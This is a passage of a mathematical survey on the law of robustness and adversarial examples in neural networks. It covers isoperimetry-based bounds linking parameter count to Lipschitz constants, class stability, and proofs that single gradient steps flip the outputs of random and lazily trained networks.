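Under isoperimetry with constant c, an L-Lipschitz function of a random input stays within a few multiples of L√(c/d) of its mean on almost all inputs. The sphere and the Gaussian satisfy this condition, and Bubeck and Sellke add two more examples, the uniform distribution on a hypercube of diameter 1 and a Gaussian plus an independent random vector of small norm. The uniform distribution on a lower-dimensional surface also satisfies it if the surface curves inward strongly enough everywhere, as a sphere does (the exact condition is a lower bound on its Ricci curvature). In that case the law holds with the surface's own dimension in place of d.

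Inputs on a line segment do not satisfy isoperimetry with a constant c that stays fixed as the dimension d grows. Let x = (t, 0, …, 0) with t uniform between −1 and 1. The first coordinate is a 1-Lipschitz function with mean 0, and it differs from its mean by at least ½ with probability ½. Under isoperimetry, that probability is at most 2·exp(−d/(8c)), so c must be at least about d/11. With c = d/11, the factor √(nd/(cp)) in the size law becomes √(11n/p), which does not depend on d.

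The bound depends on d and c only through the ratio d/c, which acts as an effective dimension. This ratio is of order d for the sphere and at most about 11 for the segment, however many coordinates the inputs have.

Neighbouring pixels of a photograph depend on each other, so the effective dimension of images is probably far below the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. It is unclear how well these estimates suit the law, because isoperimetry depends on the size of the surface the data lie on as well as its dimension. For example, a sphere of radius ½ behaves like a unit sphere of four times the dimension, because a function with the same Lipschitz constant varies less across it.

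For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd between about 1 and 10 million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. The old rule of one parameter per training example gives 60,000, which is at least as close to the jump as the law's lower figure, although Bubeck and Sellke judge the law far more accurate here.

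The ImageNet comparison is even less reliable. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension in the thousands, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, and suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters are too small. But they also cite an estimate of 40 for the effective dimension, which makes nd only 560 million, a size that networks had already reached. They call the whole discussion highly speculative.

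Data with separate classes raise another problem, because a smooth function can take a different value on each class and so be far from its overall mean. The theorem therefore allows a mixture of k isoperimetric distributions, but it requires 10⁴·k·log(8k/δ) ≤ nε². For ten components and δ = 0.1, that means about 670,000 training examples even when ε is close to 1, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. A more careful proof could probably lower the constant.

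The law is weaker if the data satisfy only a Poincaré inequality, a weaker condition under which the variance of every function is at most a constant times its mean squared gradient. For such data, Bubeck and Sellke state that they could prove a lower bound of order n√d/p on the Lipschitz constant. Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded then requires n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10 instead of 153.6 million.

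### Laws for any bounded data

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the condition altogether. They assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm, and keep the noise and the bounded parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits the data ε below the noise level then has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon}{32}\sqrt{\frac{n}{p\ln(36WJ/\epsilon)+\ln(2/\delta)}}.$$

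The proof uses the same grid of functions as before, but its concentration inequality holds on every bounded set and has no factor d in the exponent, so the resulting lower bound has no factor d either. Wu and colleagues infer that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. The weaker bound allows this but does not prove it, and the stronger bound still applies to isoperimetric data.

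They also claim that their bound is tight and that it proves the conjecture by Bubeck and colleagues for weights of limited size. In both claims, they seem to confuse the width with the number of parameters. The conjectured rate for width m, √(n/m), corresponds to √(nd/p), which is √d times √(n/p).

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues explain why a bound without isoperimetry is likely to be empty. A function with values between −1 and 1 cannot stray far from its mean, whatever its Lipschitz constant L, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it strays by a given amount. On an arbitrary bounded set, knowing L improves on that inequality only if L is below 2 divided by the set's diameter. For the unit ball this threshold is 1, but any function that fits both a +1 and a −1 label there has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so knowing L gives no improvement.

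The constants in Wu and colleagues' bound confirm this. The bound exceeds 1 only if p·ln(36WJ/ε) is below nε²/1024. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, with high probability no function in a class that small fits the noise, however steep the function is.

Wu and colleagues have a second theorem, which puts no limit on the number or size of the parameters. For d of at least 3, any function that fits ε below the noise level has

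$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{n^{1/d}}{C_4}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{8}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right),$$

with a number C₄ that is slightly above 96 when n and d are large. The reason is crowding. Among n points in a d-dimensional unit ball, some lie within a distance of order n^(−1/d) of each other, and noise gives close neighbours different labels. The proof works with averages instead of individual pairs. A function that fits ε below the noise level has an expected error on new data at least ε above its training error, while for L-Lipschitz functions this gap is at most of order L/n^(1/d). For n points spaced n^(−1/d) apart, Wu and colleagues describe a fit with a slope of at most 2n^(1/d), so the rate is the right one.

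Over-parameterisation cannot lower this bound, which the paper calls the curse of big data, but the bound matters only for enormous data sets. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3072), or about 1.004, and the proved bound is below 0.002. The bound exceeds 1 only with more than 768^d training examples.

Their practical advice for large data sets is to use fewer examples or to pad the inputs with extra coordinates. Padding with constants would not help, because it leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, so the smoothest possible fit is as steep as before. A model that stops fitting when its training error reaches the noise level avoids the bound without discarding any data.

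Too little data can also lead to high error. Wu and colleagues prove this for any algorithm that returns an L-Lipschitz function. For any a between 0 and ½, there is a distribution on which the algorithm's expected error exceeds σ² by at least the smaller of a and ¼ if it has fewer than ½·(2L/(1 − 2a))^d examples. With L = 1 and a = ¼, the threshold is 4^d/2, which is 524,288 examples in ten dimensions. This is a worst case over all distributions, and it applies even to algorithms that do not fit the noise.

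### Clean labels

If the labels contain no noise, σ² is zero and no function can have a training error below it, so the law does not apply. No general law could hold in this case. If each input's label is its first coordinate, for example, a linear function with d parameters and Lipschitz constant 1 fits any number of examples exactly.

One reply is that real labels contain errors. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3 per cent of the data in the most-cited data sets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If labels of +1 and −1 are flipped at random at that rate, σ² is 4 · 0.033 · 0.967, or about 0.13. For an exact fit, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is then about a third of its value for coin-flip labels. The number of parameters needed for a constant slope falls from nd to about nd/8, which is 20 million parameters for CIFAR-10, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

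But this calculation treats the errors as random given the image. If annotators always make the same mistake on the same kind of image, the wrong label is a predictable function of the image and adds nothing to σ².

Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest reading σ² more loosely, as the difficult part of the learning problem, measured by the ordinary test error of reasonably good models (a couple of per cent for MNIST). The theorem does not support this reading, because an image that is hard for current models can still have a definite label.

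Von Berg and colleagues weaken the premise in their own law for classifiers by replacing the noise level with R*, the lowest expected error rate of any classifier in the class. R* can be positive even with clean labels, if no classifier in the class represents the true rule. If the labels are clean and the class contains the true rule, as may well be the case for a very wide network, R* is zero and their law adds nothing to the original.

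Even with noisy labels, the law applies only to models that fit some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one could avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter as confirmation.

### Other loss functions

The law measures fit by squared error, while most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law to all losses of the form

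$$D_\phi(y,\hat y)=\phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\langle\nabla\phi(\hat y),\,y-\hat y\rangle,$$

where φ is a strictly convex function. These are called Bregman divergences, and they measure how far φ at the label y lies above the tangent plane that touches φ at the prediction ŷ. Squared error and cross-entropy are both special cases.

The argument works for Bregman losses because the average label E[y | x] is the best possible prediction for every one of them. The lowest expected loss therefore depends only on the data, so "fitting below the noise level" is still well defined. For K outputs, the lower bound has the same rate √(nd/p) up to logarithms but is smaller by a factor of K. Peter's theorem for several outputs reduces the bound by at most a factor of √K.

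In the classification example of Das and colleagues, the model outputs class probabilities, so the law bounds how steeply those probabilities change. The attacker, however, tries to change which class has the highest probability.

### Steep scores and fragile decisions

Multiplying a score by a positive constant changes its Lipschitz constant but none of its decisions. Fixing the labels at ±1 solves this problem only within the theorem. If a score f fits those labels exactly, 0.001·f is just as fragile, but its squared error is 0.998 on every training example, so it no longer counts as a fit. The law therefore covers f but not 0.001·f, even though a user cannot tell the two classifiers apart.

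The Lipschitz constant also depends on the steepest slope anywhere, even where inputs almost never fall. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A function made of narrow bumps around the training points has this property, because a new random input in high dimension almost never lands on a bump. Whether there is a trade-off between size and smoothness therefore depends on how one measures smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke cite a proof that there is none when the measure is the Barron norm of a two-layer network.

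*The Price of Robustness* replaces the Lipschitz constant with a quantity that depends only on decisions. The class stability S(f) of a classifier f is the average margin of a random input:

$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[h_f(x)\big],\qquad h_f(x)=\inf\{\|x-z\|_2:\ f(z)\neq f(x)\}.$$

Rescaling a score does not change S(f), and neither does a steep slope that never carries the score across the decision boundary.

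The first version of the law concerns a finite class of N classifiers, with log N at least n. It assumes isoperimetry and mild regularity of the classifiers and the input space. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier whose training error is at most R* − ε satisfies

$$S(f)<\max\left\{\frac{3C_5}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\log N}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6C_5}{\epsilon}}\right\},$$

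where C₅ is an absolute constant. Here log N plays the part of the parameter count. If it is about n, the average margin is at most of order 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 when one ignores the constants. An average margin that does not shrink with d requires log N of order nd.

The restriction to finite classes is fairly mild, because a computer that stores p weights in 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16p) networks, so log N is at most about 11p. Von Berg and colleagues mention networks with coarsely rounded weights as one case that their theorem covers but the original law does not.

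Their proof turns the classifier back into a smooth function. It first restricts f to the inputs whose margin exceeds S/2, where S is the average margin. Two such inputs with different labels are more than S/2 apart, and f changes by 2 between them, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4/S on this set. A classical theorem extends the restricted function to the whole space with the same Lipschitz constant, and the argument of Bubeck and Sellke applies to the extension. The restriction leaves out few inputs, because the margin is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input and isoperimetry keeps it near its mean. With S = 0.2, c = 1 and d = 3,072, the probability of a margin below 0.1 is at most about 2 in 10 million.

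High class stability does not make a classifier robust on its training data, or even correct. Take coin-flip labels on the sphere, and let the classifier answer +1 everywhere except in a tiny ball around each training input labelled −1. It fits all the labels. A new random input is nearly perpendicular to every training input and so about 1.4 away from it, which gives a class stability of about 1.4. Yet about half of the training inputs are as close to the boundary as one likes. (Storing the centres of the balls takes about nd/2 numbers, so the example respects the law.)

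For infinite classes, class stability alone is not enough. Von Berg and colleagues give the example of the scores w·tanh(x), where an arbitrarily small change of w from positive to negative flips nearly every answer. No finite grid of weights can then stand in for all the others. They therefore use the average of |g(x)|/Lip(g), where g is the score, and call it the normalised co-stability. This is the margin-over-Lipschitz radius averaged over inputs, so it is never larger than the class stability, and multiplying g by a constant leaves it unchanged. If the weights have limited size, a classifier that fits ε below R* satisfies

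$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|g(x)|}{\mathrm{Lip}(g)}<\max\left\{\frac{3C_5}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}\sqrt{c\log(1+60WJ/\eta)},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6C_5}{\epsilon}}\right\},$$

where η is the precision of the grid. The published statement allows any positive η, but the theorem behind it has an extra error term proportional to Jη, so η has to be small. This affects the bound only through the logarithm.

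### Stability and width in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues also measured both kinds of stability in trained networks. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They kept only networks that reached at least 99 per cent training accuracy, so they left out the eight-layer network of width 128 that failed to do so on CIFAR-10 within 400 epochs. To estimate an input's margin, they attacked it at increasing radii until the prediction changed.

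Class stability and normalised co-stability both rose with width and then levelled off, as test accuracy did. Standard weight norms followed accuracy less closely. Class stability also rose with width in MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1, so the pattern does not depend on a continuous score.

The results are consistent with the direction of the law but do not test its rate. The widest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd. At that size, the upper bound on stability still grows like √p, but the measured stability has already levelled off. Von Berg and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited stability of the best classifier that such networks can represent.

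That best classifier's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at only around 50 per cent. Wide margins around wrong answers also raise the average margin, so they count as stability. The measured margins are upper estimates of the true margins because they come from attacks.

Von Berg and colleagues also varied the data, training four-layer networks on Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions, with labels that a linear rule can predict. When the isoperimetry constant was of order 1, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as it did on the image data. With a larger variance, and so a larger constant, stability rose and fell irregularly and declined at the largest widths. They caution that confirming this would require testing more widths and more complex data.

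### From training points to new data

None of these laws bounds robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a small robust error on new data should come with a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, but leave the exact relationship open.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, show how different the two tasks can be. If inputs with different labels are at least 2s apart and the radius r is below s/2, some ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, correctly classifies every point within distance r of each of n training inputs in d dimensions. They prove only that about √(nd) parameters are necessary, so fewer than nd may be enough.

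Now let the two classes fill whole regions A and B of the unit cube, again at least 2s apart. A smooth robust classifier always exists, namely the sign of

$$\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}.$$

This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s and withstands every perturbation smaller than s. But a network may need a very large number of parameters to approximate it. Li and colleagues prove that for some A and B, a ReLU network needs exponentially many parameters in d to achieve low robust error. This remains true for arbitrarily small perturbation radii, and even when a flat boundary separates A from B.

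The case of a flat boundary is surprising, because a single linear unit then classifies every unperturbed input correctly. An example starts with a grid of all points in a hyperplane whose coordinates are multiples of 0.2 between 0 and 1. Each point gets an arbitrary label and is shifted very slightly above the hyperplane if the label is +1 and below it if the label is −1. The hyperplane separates the two classes, but with a tiny margin. A classifier that is robust at a radius larger than the shift must also give the right label at the original grid points, which all lie in the hyperplane.

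In ten dimensions there are 6⁹ such points, or about 10 million, and in twenty dimensions there are about 600 trillion. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, it is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Unless the networks are exponentially large in the dimension, they therefore cannot produce every labelling of the grid.

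If the data lie on a surface of dimension k, Li and colleagues show that a number of parameters exponential in k is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. With k around 10, this number is far smaller than one exponential in d, with d in the thousands.

The labels in the grid example are arbitrary, whereas most images close to a photograph of a cat also show a cat. The theorem proves that hard distributions exist but not that image data are among them. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, more than any fault in the training algorithms, explains the low robust accuracy of trained networks on new data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers a related explanation, that a network minimising its training error learns simple features first and neglects the more complex ones that robustness requires.

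More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, try to connect the law to robust generalisation directly. Within a distance r of a training input, an L-Lipschitz function changes by at most Lr. If its squared training error is at most σ² − ε, its training error under attack is therefore at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)². On new data, no function has an expected error below σ², attacked or not. The robust error on new data thus exceeds the robust training error by at least

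$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\epsilon}+Lr\big)^2.$$

If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, the fit is exact, L = 5 and r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. This gap comes from fitting the noise and would exist without any attack. The inequality shows that a smooth fit can have low robust error on its training data and still do worse on new data. It gives no information once Lr reaches σ − √(σ² − ε).

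More and colleagues then ask how steep such a function has to be. Considering all L-Lipschitz functions together, they obtain the order n^(1/d) again. They also derive a bound for functions whose squared robust loss has an expected value of at most q. Up to constants that depend on d, it is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\Delta}{r\sqrt{\sigma^2-\epsilon}+D\,n^{-1/d}+r\sqrt{\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\epsilon-n^{-1/d}-\sqrt{q/n},$$

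where D is the diameter of the input region and Δ has to be positive. For a fixed radius r, this bound levels off at order 1/r as n grows, while n^(1/d) keeps rising. More and colleagues conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes when one looks only at functions with low error. But these functions still fit the data below the noise level, so the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues applies to every one of them. The change of order must come from the method of proof, since selecting some of the functions cannot make them less steep.

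The new bound is also informative only with exponentially many examples. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and ε is at most 1, so Δ is barely positive even if the omitted constants are as small as 1. The paper covers squared error only and reports no experiments. Neither of its bounds includes the number of parameters, which More and colleagues note would enter only through a further assumption on the data, such as isoperimetry.

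## Wide networks with random or barely changed weights

The size laws limit what the best network of a given size can do, but they don't give the margin of a wide network with random weights, which is where training starts. In the Euclidean norm, that margin is about ‖x‖/√d at almost any width. The decision boundary is rarely much closer than this, which De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) present as a guarantee in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*. It is also rarely much further away, which other papers present as a weakness.

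An untrained network gets about half of its answers wrong on a balanced two-class task, so these theorems concern input changes that flip the network's answer, whether or not it was right. They are relevant to trained networks because lazy training leaves the weights close to their initial values.

### A random linear function

Let f(x) = w·x, with the d entries of w drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The decision boundary is the hyperplane w·x = 0, at a distance of |w·x|/‖w‖ from x. For a fixed x, the score w·x is normal with standard deviation ‖x‖, so it equals Z‖x‖ for a standard normal Z. The squared length of w is a sum of d terms with mean 1, so ‖w‖ is close to √d. Hence

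$$\text{margin}\ \approx\ |Z|\,\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

|Z| is below 2 about 95 per cent of the time and below 0.1 only 8 per cent of the time, so the distance to the boundary is usually between 0.1‖x‖/√d and 2‖x‖/√d.

For an image, the distance scale ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value. If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the norm is 0.5 · √3072, or about 27.7, and the distance scale is 0.5. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image shifts each number by about 0.009, a little over two grey levels.

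A Euclidean radius of 0.5 is also a common choice in robustness tests on CIFAR-10, so whether a network passes depends on the constant in front of ‖x‖/√d. With the random linear function, 68 per cent of such images have a margin below 0.5. The share would be 26 per cent if all margins were three times as large, and 99.7 per cent if they were a third as large. The scaling is the same in all three cases, so a theorem with an unspecified constant is consistent with each of them.

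Random noise of the same length is nearly harmless. A step of length 0.5 at right angles to x, in a direction chosen without knowledge of w, changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.5, while the score itself has standard deviation 27.7. The probability that the sign flips is the angle between the old and new inputs divided by π, which is 0.018/π, or about 0.6 per cent. An attacker who knows w can step along it instead and change the score by 0.5 · ‖w‖, or about 27.7. This is larger than the typical random change by a factor of √d, because all d small changes push the score the same way.

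### What the Gaussian-process argument adds

De Palma and colleagues show that, in the limit where all hidden layers become infinitely wide, the score of a random deep network does not vary wildly between nearby inputs, even though the network is not linear. In that limit, the scores at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and its covariance K(x, x′) = E[f(x)f(x′)] fully determines its distribution. (This K is not the neural tangent kernel.) The limit theorem covers fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling, and skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one.

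The proof needs two properties of K. For some constants C and M,

$$\sqrt{K(x,x)}\ \ge\ C\|x\|,\qquad \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2}\ \le\ MC\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The typical score at x is therefore at least C‖x‖, and a single step of length r, chosen in advance, typically changes it by at most MCr. For fully connected networks, M is 1. For convolutional networks, M is the square root of the number of pixels in the input divided by the number in the layer before the final fully connected stage.

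An attacker can choose any step in a ball, so the proof has to bound the largest change in the score over that ball. De Palma and colleagues fix the score at x and study how the rest of the function fluctuates around its conditional mean. Dudley's theorem bounds the expected maximum of the fluctuation by counting how many small balls it takes to cover the large one, and the Borell–TIS inequality shows that the maximum rarely exceeds its expectation by much. The boundary is therefore close to x only if the score at x is unusually small, which happens with probability roughly proportional to the ball's radius.

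They state the result for the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, known as the ℓ¹ norm. With probability at least 1 − δ over the weights, no boundary lies within an ℓ¹ distance of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\delta\,\|x\|_2}{M\left(12\sqrt{\ln 4d}+8\ln d\,\sqrt{\ln 2d}+2\sqrt\pi\right)}.$$

Dividing by √d gives a Euclidean radius, which is δ‖x‖/√d up to logarithms when M is a constant.

Those logarithms greatly reduce the guaranteed radius. For the image above and a fully connected network, the Euclidean radius is 0.00385·δ, where δ is the accepted failure probability. Changing one number in a stored image by one grey level is a change of length 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the guaranteed radius is smaller than the smallest possible change to the image file for any δ. For δ = 0.1, the random linear function has a radius of 0.063, about 160 times the guaranteed one. De Palma and colleagues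 acknowledge that their prefactor is not sharp, and the theorem is best read as a statement about scaling.

Their bound for a single direction fixed in advance is much better. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network's answer stays the same along a segment of length π‖x‖δ/(2M + π). For a step of length 0.5 from the same image, the chance of a flip is therefore at most 3 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the linear function. Random noise must be comparable in length to the image before it is likely to change the answer.

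In experiments, they attacked 200 random residual networks at ten random inputs each for every input dimension d. The median Euclidean distance to an adversarial example stayed roughly constant as d grew, as the theory predicts for pixel values of fixed size. They then trained networks of the same design on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training hardly changed the distances for MNIST images but shortened those for CIFAR-10 by a factor of about three. That factor is minor for a scaling law, but at a test radius of 0.5 it can determine whether a network mostly passes or mostly fails.

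De Palma and colleagues also extend the guarantee to networks trained by Bayesian inference, assuming that the true labels come from a random network of the same kind. Under that assumption, however, the boundary between true labels is typically at a distance of ‖x‖/√d from an input x, so the correct label would often change under alterations that people do not notice in photographs.

### Attacks that succeed at this scale

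De Palma and colleagues prove only that adversarial examples are not much closer than ‖x‖/√d. They cite arguments from high-dimensional geometry for the claim that adversarial examples are not much farther away either. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and the classifier gives both answers reasonably often, most inputs must lie near the decision boundary. These arguments depend on the distribution of the inputs and do not explain why simple gradient methods find adversarial examples so easily. A series of papers on random weights explains, for any fixed input, both why adversarial examples are this close and why gradient methods find them easily.

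Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, began with random networks in which each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the one before. With probability approaching 1, moving the input x along the gradient by about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the network's output, where d is the input dimension. If x is scaled to length √d, this distance is 1 up to logarithmic factors, and the output is at most about √(log d) in size. Inactive ReLU units effectively delete columns from the weight matrices, but a random matrix that strongly reduces dimension still reaches every output direction after losing most of its columns. The gradient is a product of such matrices, so its length stays above a constant throughout a neighbourhood of x. Following it therefore brings the output to zero within a distance of order √(log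 d).

Under this condition, a two-layer network has far fewer hidden units than inputs, so the theorem does not cover very wide networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, covered much larger widths and replaced the long path with one step. They show that, at the same input scale, the score and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, and that the gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d. The network is therefore almost linear near x, and one step of constant length along the gradient crosses the boundary. For ReLU, they note that a step along the sum of all a_k·w_k would also work. That direction does not depend on the input, so an attacker can compute it once and choose only the sign for each input.

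The limit on the width comes from the proof of near-linearity. The proof must show that the gradient is almost constant throughout a d-dimensional ball, so it applies a union bound over a finite grid of points. A larger width m needs a finer grid. For smooth activations, the gradient's change over a step of constant length is bounded by a quantity of order √((log m)/d). This is small only if log m is much smaller than d, so the width must be below exponential in d. For ReLU, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. At d = 3,072, a step of length 1 switches any given unit with a probability of at most about 7 per cent, but making this kind of bound hold uniformly over the ball requires a width between about d·log²d and exp(d^0.24).

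With the constants set to 1, no width meets both ReLU conditions at d = 3,072, because the lower limit is about 198,000 and the upper limit is below 1,000. The paper's experiments suggest that the result may still hold outside these conditions. In random two-layer networks with more than 50 inputs and 50 units, a step along the gradient flipped all 10,000 sampled answers, and the average step required hardly depended on the width or the dimension.

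Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any constant depth. The result holds if the width of each layer, including the input, is polynomial in the width of every other. More precisely, the smallest width must exceed a power of the logarithm of the largest, with a power that grows with depth. The working assumption in their proof uses an exponent of 240 per hidden layer. With one hidden layer and a largest dimension of 3,072, the smallest width would have to exceed (ln 3072)^240, which is more than 10^200, so this theorem too applies only in the limit and not to any existing network.

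Their paper also shows why the depth needs a limit. As signals pass through random ReLU layers, the angle between any two inputs shrinks. For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine of this angle rises from 0 to 0.32 after one very wide layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. At a depth of at least d³, and for a suitable range of widths, the network gives almost the same score to every input on the unit sphere with probability at least 0.9, and it then has no adversarial examples because it gives every input the same answer.

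The remaining restriction on width left open whether exponentially wide networks, and the Gaussian processes they approach, might be more robust than merely very wide ones. Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limit in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their theorem requires only that the width and d both go to infinity, at any relative rate, and it covers a broad class of activations.

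The gradient is hard to analyse because it depends on the same random weights as the score. Montanari and Wu split each hidden unit's weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. The parts along x, together with the output weights, determine the score at x and how strongly each unit responds to small changes. The perpendicular parts are independent of these quantities. Given the score, the gradient is therefore a small multiple of x plus an independent Gaussian vector, which makes it possible to calculate how the score changes along this single line. The proof no longer has to control the gradient throughout a ball, the requirement that led to the earlier width limits. The step must be longer than ‖x‖/√d by a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly. Even the linear case requires this for the success probability to approach 1, because |Z| is unbounded.

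| Result | Network | Condition on width | How the attack moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, constant depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | Follows the gradient |
| Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Two layers | Smooth activation: below exponential in d. ReLU: about d·log²d to exp(d^0.24) | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, constant depth | Smallest width above a power of the logarithm of the largest | One gradient step |
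| Montanari and Wu | Two or more layers, general activations | Goes to infinity, with no upper limit | One gradient step |

Researchers have since taken up convolutional networks as well, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Widening a random network does not move its decision boundary farther from its inputs, because on the unit sphere in d dimensions a random two-layer network has a score of order 1 and a slope of order √d at any width. The law of robustness does not rule out a constant slope once a network has about nd parameters, where n is the number of training points, but random weights do not achieve it, so any gain in robustness has to come from training.

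### Weights that stay near their start

Lazy training moves the weights so little that one might expect the weakness to survive it. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that it does, for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs of length 1 and the scaling

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_s\cdot x),\qquad a_s=\pm1.$$

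The entries of each weight vector w_s start as independent standard normals, the a_s stay fixed, and every w_s must end within C₀/√m of its start. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a weight vector starts with a length of about 28. With m = 10,000 and C₀ = 10, it may move by at most 0.1, which is less than half a per cent of that length.

If the width lies between d^2.4 and C₄·exp(d^0.24), then for a fixed input, with high probability, one gradient step of length O(1/√d) flips the answer. This holds simultaneously for all networks that satisfy the limit on weight movement. The result therefore applies to any training method, including early stopping and adversarial training, as long as the final weights are within that limit. Multiplying the weights by a positive constant doesn't change a network's answers, so the theorem also covers lazy networks rescaled in this way.

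Wang and colleagues compare the trained network with its random start. Because the output is scaled by 1/√m, moving the weights of each of the m units by at most C₀/√m changes the score by at most C₀ on an input of length 1, so the score remains bounded. The gradient starts with a length of order √d. Training can change it much only by switching units on or off, and a unit can switch only if its input was within C₀/√m of zero at the start. With high probability, only about √m of the units, up to a constant factor, start that close to zero, and the gradient keeps a length of at least √d/4. They also show that the gradient stays nearly constant along the attack. Since the score is bounded and the gradient's length is of order √d, the decision boundary is at a distance of order 1/√d from the input.

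A bound on robust accuracy follows for any data distribution on the unit sphere. If the attack fails on a fixed input with probability at most γ, the expected share of inputs on which it fails is also at most γ. By Markov's inequality, that share exceeds 10 per cent with probability at most 10γ. So, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, all lazy networks from the same random start have a robust error of at least 0.9.

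These results don't give a usable number for MNIST, where d = 784. With C₄ = 1, no width is permitted until d reaches about 3 million. The bounds in the proof are also loose. For C₀ = 10, γ = 0.1 and d = 784, they guarantee only that the score is at most 13.5 and the gradient has length at least 7. Crossing the boundary could then take a step of length 13.5/7 ≈ 1.9, nearly twice the length of the input.

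The distance was much shorter in experiments. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 units to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, at image sizes from 5 by 5 to 28 by 28 pixels, and stopped training if any unit left the allowed region. All networks had a test error below 1 per cent. The gradient grew roughly like √d, and the shortest successful step shrank roughly like 1/√d. They then used adversarial training, moving the weights back into the region after every step. With 1,000 units and C₀ = 10, the networks withstood perturbations up to a radius of about 5/√d, beyond which robust accuracy fell sharply to zero. At d = 784 this radius is 0.18 of the input's length.

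For the CIFAR-10 image above, a constant of 5 would put the threshold at 2.5, five times the test radius of 0.5. Nobody has shown that the constant carries over from the easy task of telling 0 from 1. But the example shows that a network can be vulnerable in the theorem's sense, at the scale ‖x‖/√d, and still pass a standard test.

Wang and colleagues also fixed the radius at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy dropped quickly to zero when the limit was below about 25/√m, and with slightly more movement the networks withstood every attack in the test. They suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. Their definition of that regime, however, allows any constant C₀, so a network with C₀ = 30 is still lazy. For 1,000 units, 25/√m is 0.79, or under 3 per cent of a weight vector's initial length. The theorem is consistent with this result because a larger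 C₀ raises the bound on the score, and therefore the perturbation an attacker may need. Fitting more or harder examples can also require more movement, so C₀ may not stay constant as the data set grows.

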